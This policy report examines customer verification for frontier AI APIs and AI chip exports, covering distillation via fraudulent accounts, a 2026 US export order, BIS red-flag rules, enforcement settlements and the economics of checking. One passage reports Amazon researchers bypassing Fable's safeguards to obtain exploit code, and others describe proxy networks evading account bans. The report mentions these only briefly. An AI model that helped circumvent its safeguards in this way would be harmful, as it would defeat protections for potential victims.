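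A selfie that matches a passport is good evidence that the passport's holder is present, but it doesn't show whom that person works for. A hardware key stops a thief who has only a user's password from logging in, and makes it harder for the user to share one account with many people. But a dishonest user can still log in with the key and pass on other people's requests. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device or go back to the standard models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes such keys, adds that OpenAI is tightening its limits on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

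The best argument for checking users of model APIs is that the provider often cannot tell from a request whether its purpose is legitimate. Defenders and attackers both ask a model to "find the security flaws in this program." In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers examine each request and block the ambiguous ones, along with many harmless ones that resemble them. Anthropic sends the blocked requests to a weaker model. If Anthropic knows that the customer is a hospital's security team, it can reasonably let Fable answer in full. Vetting lets the provider help legitimate defenders without loosening the safeguards for everybody.

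### Who owns the customer

Anthropic's terms already barred use in China and some other places, but the company found that Chinese companies were signing up through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a barred region, wherever it operates. This includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic's main reasons were that such owners might have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use its model, Claude, to build competing models. An executive acknowledged that the rule would affect revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

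Suppose two Shenzhen companies each own 30 percent of a Singapore start-up. Anthropic bars the start-up because their combined stake is 60 percent, although neither owner has a majority. If one of them sells half its stake, the total falls to 45 percent and the start-up passes the numerical test. Anthropic could still refuse it, because ownership above 50 percent is only one example of control. A company wholly owned by a Chinese citizen living in Singapore also passes the numerical test, which counts only ownership by companies.

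The word "indirectly" is also somewhat unclear. If a Shenzhen company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the customer, multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 36 percent of the customer. Following control down the chain counts the full 60 percent, as the US Treasury does for ownership by sanctioned parties. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method, but the second seems closer to the announcement's purpose, since whoever controls the holding company controls its votes in the customer.

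A provider can apply these tests only if it knows the owners, and sign-up for an open account does not normally include a question about them. The rule probably matters most when a large customer negotiates a contract, and when Anthropic learns who is behind an account and can cite the rule as a ground for closing it.

### 24,000 accounts

Customers who lie at sign-up are a harder problem. In its February 2026 report on distillation, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three laboratories reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another.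 Distillers most often exploited accounts from programmes for education, security research and start-ups, where Anthropic has since strengthened verification.

Requiring identity documents would probably not have ended this scheme, but it would have made it slower, more expensive and more visible. If every account had needed a passport, and each passport could open only one account, the distillers would have needed 24,000 identities. At an assumed price of $50 each, those would cost $1.2 million, which a company training a large model can afford, though it would be hard to recruit so many people without anyone talking. With only 240 identities, each account would have had to send about 69,000 exchanges instead of about 690, which is much easier to notice. A document check would also not have caught an engineer who signed up under his own name and truthfully described himself as a software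 developer.

Anthropic instead compared behaviour across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. One prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look like somebody collecting training data. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers, which is useful for training another model by trial and error.

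Anthropic then used IP addresses and request metadata to work out who was responsible. It says this data led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

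Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it both competes with these laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls. The advisory on distillation that three US agencies issued in September 2026 makes the general account more credible, but the figures for each laboratory are Anthropic's own. Behavioural evidence can also mislead, because a firm that tests AI models sends the same template thousands of times, and a university may pay for hundreds of students with one card.

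Each provider also sees only its own accounts, so a laboratory could make its activity harder to spot by dividing its questions among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and that some partners had seen the same actors on their own systems. Sharing a suspicious IP address or payment pattern reveals less about honest customers than sharing their names would.

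### The shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny two models to foreign nationals, though the company had no means of telling which users were foreign nationals. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June and covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before Anthropic provided either model to any destination abroad, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos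 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Its other models stayed on.

The identity checks that Anthropic had begun that spring would not have solved the problem. They covered only some users, and they accept driving licences, which do not normally show citizenship. Even a passport can be inconclusive, because export law treats permanent residents of the United States like citizens, and a French passport does not show whether its holder has a green card. Business customers are even harder to check, since staff from sixty countries may use an American bank's single account.

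The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies might have to control which foreign employees and contractors could reach a restricted model through internal tools, including software that sends requests automatically. For example, a company that had connected Fable to its customer database would have had to find out the nationality of everyone who could trigger a query.

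Lutnick gave no reason for the order. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws minor. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's version, which was that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

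On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable stayed barred. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Washington had asked OpenAI to limit the release, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July.

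Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company has not described any new way to sort users by nationality, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what had changed on that point. The government had restricted who could use the models but apparently accepted a change in what one of them would answer.

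The order's legality is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. He relied on a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries but applied the requirement to foreigners everywhere. For foreigners inside the United States, the law covers only a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code.

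Commerce could reply that a rival with enough of the model's answers can copy its abilities. But a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from compiled software, and export law still excludes compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country. On 18 June, members of Congress questioned the order in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which describes it as an apparently significant new use of these powers. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

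Lifting the order did not settle the legal question, so providers still have some reason to prepare for another order. But nationality is a poor guide to how dangerous a user is. A security engineer at a hospital in Lyon counted as a foreign person in June, while an American selling hacking tools did not. A list of approved organisations, like the one in the letter of 26 June, is crude but at least takes some account of what users do.

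### When somebody else knows the user

Anthropic also offers Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The cloud company usually holds the account and takes the payment, so it is better placed than Anthropic to check who the customer is. Anthropic's ownership rule extends beyond direct customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. But Anthropic can enforce the rule on a cloud marketplace only with the cloud company's help. The networks behind the distillation campaigns spread their traffic over these platforms as well as Anthropic's own API.

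Large cloud companies at least have staff who screen customers, unlike many of the smaller firms that sell products built on a model. Suppose a company with 50 employees uses an API to run a homework helper for 200,000 pupils. The company may have passed every check, but the provider cannot tell which requests come from the same pupil. Demanding identity documents from every pupil would be unreasonable, but the provider could require the company to attach a random code to each request, always using the same code for the same pupil. If a pupil starts asking for help with malware, the provider can give the company that pupil's code and ask it to cut them off, without learning their name.

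This works only if the company is honest. An illicit proxy could invent 20,000 codes for one laboratory or give everyone the same code, so the provider still has to compare behaviour across codes, as Anthropic did across accounts. It also needs a contract that requires resellers to check their own customers and lets the provider inspect those checks. The 2024 proposal would have required something similar of foreign resellers of American cloud computing.

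Developers cannot check who uses a model once they publish its weights. Anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train away its safeguards, and the developer has no account to close. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights of its models and is one of the companies Anthropic had accused of distillation. All the models Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit.

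Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, most of what the shutdown denied foreigners in this case was available for free elsewhere. The finding does not extend to Mythos, which Anthropic described in June as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Checks on API users are most useful for abilities that no downloadable model yet has, and they become less useful as those models catch up. After that, the remaining checks have to be done by whoever hosts the downloaded model or rents out machines to run it.

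### Passports on file

Identity checks also put honest customers at risk, because people can't change their face or date of birth after a leak as they would a stolen password. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which checked identities for companies including TikTok and Uber, had left administrator credentials exposed online for more than a year, potentially giving strangers access to identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on a customer service contractor might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had been appealing decisions about their age.

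Anthropic uses a verification firm called Persona. A security researcher has reported finding part of Persona's software exposed on a government server, which led to speculation about surveillance. Persona denied the speculation, and the report did not involve leaked passports, but the episode led Discord to delay the age checks it had chosen Persona to run. OpenAI's organisation checks also run through Persona, according to the forum thread about failed verifications, so a serious breach at Persona could affect customers of both companies.

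Under Anthropic's policy, Persona collects the identity document and selfie and holds them for as long as Anthropic specifies. Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's system, for example to consider an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them. Yoti, which runs Anthropic's age check, instead deletes the images as soon as it has an answer and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*.

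Deleting everything would be harder for an identity check, because the provider needs to notice when the same passport is used for another account. The verification firm could use a secret key to turn the document number into a scrambled code, then keep the code and delete the rest, including the picture. An attacker who stole the codes without the key could not recover the numbers. With the rest deleted, though, nobody could later re-examine a forged passport or tell an investigator which person had opened an account. A provider might reasonably keep full records for customers of a model like Mythos, where an investigation is more likely, and delete them quickly for everybody else.

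Behavioural monitoring also intrudes on privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that the policy hurts it with customers. What people type may reveal more about them than a passport does, but these records expire after a month, while a stolen passport scan can remain useful to a thief for years.

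## Acting on a warning sign and answering for failures

When checks on chip buyers, cloud customers or API users turn up warning signs, someone has to decide how to respond. At Super Micro, compliance staff put suspicious shipments on hold, but prosecutors say a board member worked to get the holds lifted. US export law has the most detailed procedure for responding to warning signs, which BIS has published since 1996.

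### From a red flag to a decision

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lets an exporter believe what a customer says, with no general duty to verify it, if nothing about the order looks odd. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about the end use, the end user or the final destination before going ahead. Some red flags are general, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Others are specific, such as an order from a distributor that could not be the end user, which leaves the real user unknown. Little of this leniency remains for AI chips, because the November 2026 rule also requires exporters to examine who owns their customers.

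An exporter must not avoid information that could explain a warning sign, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss where the product is going. Such a policy does not protect the company, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a higher penalty. The law can also treat what one employee knows as known to the whole firm, so a company needs a way for technicians and salespeople to report doubts to somebody senior.

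The exporter then reviews all the evidence again. It may ship if the answers explain the red flag. If they don't and it ships anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation in the legal sense. An exporter that still has doubts should either refuse the order or send everything it knows to BIS, usually as a licence application, and wait. An exporter that is satisfied should write down what it asked and why the answers resolved its concerns. Export rules already require companies to keep records of their transactions for five years.

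Sometimes the warning comes from the government. A "red flag letter" tells a company that one of its customers may have illegally passed on the type of product the company sells. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a "Project Guardian" request asks the company to watch for a particular buyer or item, refuse or suspend any such order, and call the local enforcement office.

### An order too big for the building

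Suppose a trading company that registered in Manila eight months ago orders 200 AI servers for $60 million. The chips in them can generally go to the Philippines without a licence unless a company from China or another restricted country controls the buyer. The trader says the servers are for a data centre outside the city. Each server draws a little over 13 kilowatts including cooling, so 200 need about 2.7 megawatts. The data centre has 1 megawatt of power, which is enough for about 75.

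The seller has at least three red flags: the buyer has almost no business history, the buyer is not the user, and the site cannot run the machines. The seller should freeze the order so that only the compliance department can release it. It should not take a deposit, because that would make refusing harder.

The compliance officer should then question others as well as the trader. The data centre can say whether it has a contract with the trader and for how many racks, and the electricity company can confirm the size of the connection. The trader has to say who will own the servers, who will use them and who is paying. The officer should keep the first answers with their dates, because any later change to them is also evidence.

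Suppose the data centre shows an agreement for another 4 megawatts from April, the electricity company confirms it, and a Philippine bank confirms that it will use the servers. The red flag then has an innocent explanation, and the seller can ship 75 servers now and the rest when the extra power is available.

If the trader instead says the other 125 servers are spares, the explanation is not credible, because 75 machines would not need $37.5 million of spares. The seller should refuse the sale. A licence application would be pointless unless the trader named the real user.

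The hardest case is a trader who responds by cutting the order to 75 servers. The new order fits the building, and its paperwork may be perfect. But the seller has to weigh everything it has learned, including that the trader first wanted 125 servers it had nowhere to run. Unless somebody explains the original number, the seller should still refuse, because the trader may be buying the rest elsewhere.

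US export law does not generally require a seller to report an order it has turned down, whereas a bank must report suspicious transactions. Reporting is still worthwhile, because a rejected buyer can approach another server maker the same day and BIS can warn that company. If the servers have already reached a barred user, the seller must stop repairing and supporting them, because servicing a product it knows was exported illegally is itself a violation.

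### Who answers when a check fails

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* quotes the basic civil prohibition, which does not mention intent. Under this standard, which lawyers call strict liability, a company that ships to a listed party without a licence has broken the prohibition even if it made an honest mistake.

Even under strict liability, if a customer makes an honest purchase and sends the servers to China a year later, the customer has committed the violation, and the seller is generally liable only if it knew or had reason to know. The seller is at greater risk when the customer has a hidden Chinese parent, because the headquarters test applies regardless of what the seller knew, so the sale needed a licence from the start.

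Criminal liability requires a wilful act, which broadly means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). Courts can convict companies as well as individuals.

A documented check does not guarantee protection. In October 2004 BIS (2004) proposed a safe harbour that would have shielded exporters that followed a set of steps, but it never adopted the safe harbour. The proposal would also have deleted a sentence stating that the guidance "does not change or interpret" the export rules, and that sentence is still there.

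Good records mainly help a seller show that it had no reason to know. BIS also takes a working compliance programme into account when it sets a penalty. But records can hurt a seller that noticed a problem and did nothing, because ignoring a red flag may itself be evidence of "reason to know" (Mayer Brown, 2025).

### Four settlements

No large AI chip seller has yet settled a case over diverted servers. The closest precedents involve hard drives, chip-design tools, factory equipment and sensors.

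| Company and date | Sales concerned | Penalty | Main warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | More than $1 billion of hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | Its competitors had stopped selling to Huawei |
| Cadence, July 2025 | $45.3 million of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $95.3 million to BIS; more than $140 million including the criminal case | Its staff installed equipment on the university's campus |
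| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $126.3 million of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer | $252.5 million | BIS had told it in writing that SMIC needed a licence |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $72.4 million of sensors and software to Huawei | $36.2 million to BIS; $44 million including surrendered profits | Several suppliers had warned it |

Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives on 429 occasions, according to JD Supra. Its penalty was the largest BIS had imposed without a criminal case, but was less than 30 percent of the sales. BIS said the penalty was about twice the profit from those sales and let Seagate pay in instalments over five years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*. When every competitor turns down a large customer, a seller should find out why before it agrees to sell.

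The Cadence case is the most useful one for designing customer checks, because many employees each had some evidence of who the customer was. China's National University of Defense Technology had been on the Commerce Entity List since February 2015, partly for building the TianHe supercomputers, and it bought from Cadence under the name Central South CAD Center. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the customer's address in Cadence's database did not exist but closely resembled one on the university's campus. Sales staff in China sent the customer's employees training invitations that named the university. A technician described one site as a "military based campus".

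Managers outside China had clues too. In 2016 a vice president wrote that the customer made chips for the TianHe supercomputer, which was largely why the university had been listed. In 2020 a credit manager, who had never obtained financial information about the customer, reported that "there is literally nothing about them in English". The finance department treated the lack of information as a credit risk, and Cadence then exported another $15.6 million.

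In January 2019, Cadence had obtained a letter from the customer giving assurances about who would use the tools. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* concludes that a customer's certificate cannot overcome red flags unless the seller investigates. Cadence's lawyers finally froze the account in September 2020, but the company then moved the contracts to Phytium, which employees called "the same customer". BIS now counts it as a red flag when a new customer shares managers with a listed one.

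In August 2020 the United States extended its controls on Huawei to many goods made abroad with American equipment. A Bosch compliance employee in Germany confused this with an older rule about American parts and advised by email that the company's sensors were unaffected. Managers relied on that email for four years although suppliers kept warning them, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026). In 2023 one potential supplier told them about Seagate's penalty. Bosch had blocked Huawei orders in its system, but compliance staff kept releasing them because of the same email. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but only one person on its American compliance team worked mainly on US export controls.

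BIS wrote to Applied Materials about its customer on 25 September 2020, so the company did not have to discover the problem itself. The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on a plan to finish the equipment in South Korea and ship it from there. The company later argued that the work in Korea had turned the equipment into a different product. According to Torres Trade Law, BIS replied that this idea comes from customs law and does not appear in the export rules. An exporter with a novel legal theory can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before shipping.

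Companies may find it harder to get such help. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. This is bad for small resellers and data centres, which cannot afford specialist lawyers and have the least experience with these rules.

### Reporting one's own violation

The law caps civil penalties at twice the value of the transaction or about $375,000 per violation, whichever is higher. Under BIS's guidelines, the starting figure is up to the value of the transaction for an ordinary violation and up to the legal maximum for an egregious one. Either limit is halved if the company reported itself. Bosch reported itself and paid exactly half the value of its sales. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its sales, which suggests that BIS considered its conduct egregious and gave it no credit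 for disclosure.

Reporting the sales also spared Bosch a prosecution. According to the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, Bosch disclosed them promptly, cooperated, disciplined staff and hired more compliance employees. It gave up the $11.4 million it had earned, part of which counted towards the BIS penalty. The total was still $44 million, nearly four times the profit.

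Disclosure explains only part of the difference between Bosch and Applied Materials, because misreading a rule is less serious than working around a letter from the regulator. Still, a seller that finds diverted servers has good reason to tell both BIS and the Justice Department before somebody else does. BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

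### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Sellers often rely on auditors to investigate red flags, and regulators often order audits after a failure. In most of these audits, whoever pays the auditor would prefer a clean report.

| Kind of check | Who usually pays |
|---|---|
| Audit of a mineral smelter | The smelter, sometimes with help from industry funds |
| Labour audit of a factory | The factory or a brand that buys from it |
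| Audit of a data centre that bought chips | The seller or the buyer |
| Laboratory test of chips bound for China | Presumably the exporter |
| Audits that BIS orders in a settlement | The company that broke the rules |
| Inspection by BIS officers | The government |
| Outside audit under the White House commitments | The AI company |

There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how factories got their pollution auditors. Ordinarily each factory chose and paid its own. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then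 polluted less. Chip makers could similarly pay into a fund and let BIS or an industry body assign the auditor. In the Super Micro case, this would have removed the opportunity for one of the accused to arrange for a "friendly" auditor, as he allegedly did.

Paying auditors independently is not enough if they cannot work freely. In September 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that five organisations, including Bureau Veritas of France, TÜV SÜD of Germany and RINA of Italy, would no longer inspect working conditions in Xinjiang because police controls made it too difficult to determine whether a factory used forced labour. That July the US government had warned that the authorities had reportedly detained and threatened auditors and made them use government translators, and that workers were too afraid to speak openly. Auditors who stayed could have issued certificates, but these would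 have given very little information about working conditions. A private auditor of a Chinese data centre could face the same obstacles, although counting servers does not depend on what workers are willing to say.

The newest promises about auditors concern model safety, not customers. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

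The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. They do not require an auditor to examine who buys Nvidia's chips or who holds an OpenAI account, though a company could add this to the auditor's task. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest sellers of cloud computing, are not among the six companies.

### The customer who is refused

Some customers that a seller refuses will be honest. A new company may have little online presence, and a person may share a name with somebody on a sanctions list. Sellers generally don't have to accept a customer, so these customers depend mostly on the seller's own procedures.

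OpenAI does not explain or override failed verifications, whereas Anthropic's staff consider appeals. Chip sellers usually have no formal procedure, and a buyer may never receive a quotation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give reasons when they suspend a customer over content that is illegal or breaks their terms, but not when they turn a customer away at sign-up. EU data protection law entitles people to human review of some significant automated decisions, but it is unsettled whether losing access to the newest model is significant enough.

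A company on the Commerce Entity List can petition the government to remove it. These requests go to a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The UN's Guiding Principles set a higher standard for complaint procedures. They were written for people harmed by a business, and a refused company does not always fit that description, but they work well as a test. People should be able to trust the procedure, know that it exists and get help using it. They should know its stages, roughly how long each takes and what outcomes are possible. They need reasonable access to information and advice so that they can argue on fair terms, and the seller should keep them informed of progress. Outcomes must respect human rights. The seller should learn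 from the complaints it receives, consult the people who will use the procedure and settle complaints through dialogue. If a complaint needs a ruling, an independent third party should give it.

OpenAI's verification procedure is far from adequate, since customers who do not know the reason for a decision cannot correct a mistake. An appeal in which the provider's own staff have the final say is better but still not independent. An outside arbitrator would probably be excessive for a customer who loses access to one model, but would be more reasonable for a hospital or small cloud company that loses a service its business depends on.

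The best argument against giving reasons is that they help dishonest customers do better next time, but how much they help depends on the reason. If a seller tells the Manila trader that its data centre lacks power, the trader cannot easily fake a solution, because the seller can check with the electricity company. If the seller says the trader's address matches that of a listed company, the trader can rent another office within a week. A seller can therefore be specific about facts that are hard to fake and give only a general category, such as ownership or identity, for the rest. In either case, it should let the customer send new evidence to an employee who did not make the first decision.

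## Deciding how much checking is worth its cost

With any customer check, a seller will turn away some honest customers and accept some barred ones. A seller or regulator has to decide how many of each error it can accept and how much to spend on reducing them. Few of the real error rates are known, so the worked examples in this section use invented figures unless a source is given.

### Why most flagged customers are honest

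Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, and the law bars 50 of them. A cheap automatic check catches 80 percent of the barred customers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 40 barred customers and about 498 permitted ones, so only about 7 flags in 100 are right. Most flags are wrong, even though the check is fairly good, because there are 199 permitted customers for every barred one.

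The provider could close all 538 accounts, but that would throw out about 12 honest customers for every barred one. It could instead run a fuller check on only the flagged customers, for example by contacting their banks and landlords. Suppose the fuller check costs $2,000 a customer, against $20 for the cheap one, catches 90 percent of the barred customers it examines and wrongly fails 5 percent of the honest ones. It would then catch 36 of the 40 barred customers and wrongly fail about 25 honest ones, so about 59 percent of the customers who fail it would be barred. The total cost would be about $1.3 million.

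A size threshold may do more than either check. Suppose 200 of the customers rent very large amounts of computing, 10 of the 50 barred customers are among them, and those 10 use 90 percent of the computing that barred customers get.

| What the provider does | Cost | Barred customers found | Honest customers wrongly flagged | Share of barred customers' computing cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check on all 10,000 | $0.2 million | 40 | 498 | 80% |
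| Cheap check on all, then the fuller check on those flagged | $1.3 million | 36 | 25 | 72% |
| Fuller check on all 10,000 | $20 million | 45 | 498 | 90% |
| Fuller check on the 200 largest only | $0.4 million | 9 | 10 | 81% |

Checking only the 200 largest customers cuts off more computing than the two-step check, bothers fewer honest customers and costs less than a third as much. It leaves 40 barred customers unchecked, but together they have very little computing.

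A size threshold for checks works only if the harm grows with the size of the order, as it does when someone trains a large model. It works badly against a person who wants a model's help with a pathogen, since a few dozen requests might be enough. A threshold also gives large barred customers a reason to split their orders among several providers.

The two-step figures assume that errors in the two checks are independent. In practice, a smuggler with a good forged lease may pass both checks, and a genuine start-up with no website may fail both. The fuller check should therefore use different evidence from the cheap one, such as the electricity company's records.

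### What a seller gains by not asking

Suppose a server maker expects to earn $10 million on an order that it suspects will end up in China, and there is a 5 percent chance that the authorities will find out. A fine of $100 million would cost it $5 million on average, so the sale would still be profitable. Only a fine above $200 million would make the sale unprofitable.

Whether the law allows such a fine depends on the seller's margin, because the maximum civil fine for a large sale is twice the sale's value. A server maker with a 10 percent margin makes $10 million on $100 million of sales and faces a maximum fine of $200 million. A chip designer with a 70 percent margin makes the same profit on about $14 million of sales and faces a maximum of about $29 million. The maximum fine deters a seller only if the chance of detection exceeds half its margin, which is 35 percent for the designer.

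Even with a $200 million fine, the server maker does equally well on average whether or not it refuses a barred buyer, so it has no reason to pay for a check. If a check costs $50,000 per order, one buyer in 50 is barred, and the check catches 80 percent of barred buyers, the server maker spends about $3.1 million for each one it finds. The fine would have to exceed about $260 million to make checking worthwhile.

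Real sellers may also face criminal fines and lose their right to export, which would matter far more to a large chip company than any single order. Individuals can go to prison, and most companies would rather not arm a foreign military even if it were profitable. But the employee who earns a commission on the sale does not pay the company's fine. Bosch's total bill was nearly four times its profit, which would deter a seller interested purely in profit only if it expected to be caught more than about a quarter of the time.

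In theory, raising the chance of detection deters violations as well as raising the fine does. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the server maker's break-even fine falls to $100 million. In practice, raising the chance of detection probably works better, because the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

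### What a smuggler can afford to lose

Smugglers make a similar calculation, and prices in China give some idea of the result. The B300 server, which holds eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, cannot legally be exported to China. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters story reprinted in The Standard, gives prices for late 2025 and April. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation of the trade by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, gives one for October, and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) gives one for November.

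| Date | Price in China | US price | Share of servers a smuggler could lose and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($570,000) | About $500,000 | 12% |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | 45% |
| October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) | About $550,000 | 77% |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth to a sixth of the Chinese price | 80–83% |

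The last column shows the share of servers a smuggler could lose and still break even, which is one minus the US price divided by the Chinese price. It leaves out freight, bribes and the risk of prison. In late 2025 a smuggler who lost one server in five would have lost money. By October, one who lost three in four would still have made a small profit before those costs.

These are asking prices, and some of the servers may not exist. Caijing followed a professional middleman who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. He and 40 or 50 other people waited outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, and the others all turned out to be middlemen too. After two months he had closed no deals. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had also joined the trade, and many of them fell for frauds.

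Still, the price of using banned chips in China has risen relative to the United States since 2024. That year the Financial Times found that Nvidia's banned chips were cheaper to use in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. By June 2026, renting the chips inside China cost as much as in the United States or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*. Reuters' sources attributed the rise in server prices partly to the indictment in the Super Micro case in March, but also to strong demand from Chinese AI companies and delays to legal exports of the H200 chip. Even so, buyers would probably not pay double for smuggled servers if these were still easy to get.

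A higher price gives a Chinese company less computing for its money, which is the purpose of the controls, but it also makes smuggling more profitable. At October's prices, a smuggler would make almost $1.9 million per server before expenses, enough to attract people who would not have bothered for the late-2025 premium of about $70,000. Tighter checks therefore have to keep improving to hold smuggling at the same level.

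False accounts cost far less than smuggled servers. The accounts in Anthropic's distillation report would have cost about 7.5 cents per exchange at the $50 per identity assumed earlier, and only 75 cents at $500 per identity.

### Asking thousands of agents for an anonymous company

Nobody has measured how often AI sellers miss a barred customer, but the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman have measured this for the agents who set up companies. International rules require these agents to identify the real owner of each company they sell. An untraceable company is as useful for hiding who is buying chips as it is for hiding money. Their book *Global Shell Games* opens with an arms deal between North Korea and Iran whose organisers hid behind a shell company in New Zealand and escaped.

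In 2010 and 2011, researchers emailed 3,773 agents in more than 170 countries and territories, usually twice, at least three months apart (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. In each email they asked for the price and which identity documents the agent needed.

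The researchers randomly varied the rest of the email. Some of the invented customers came from low-risk countries, while others looked like corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. Some offered to pay extra to avoid showing documents. Because the emails were assigned to agents at random, any systematic difference in the replies had to come from the customer's profile.

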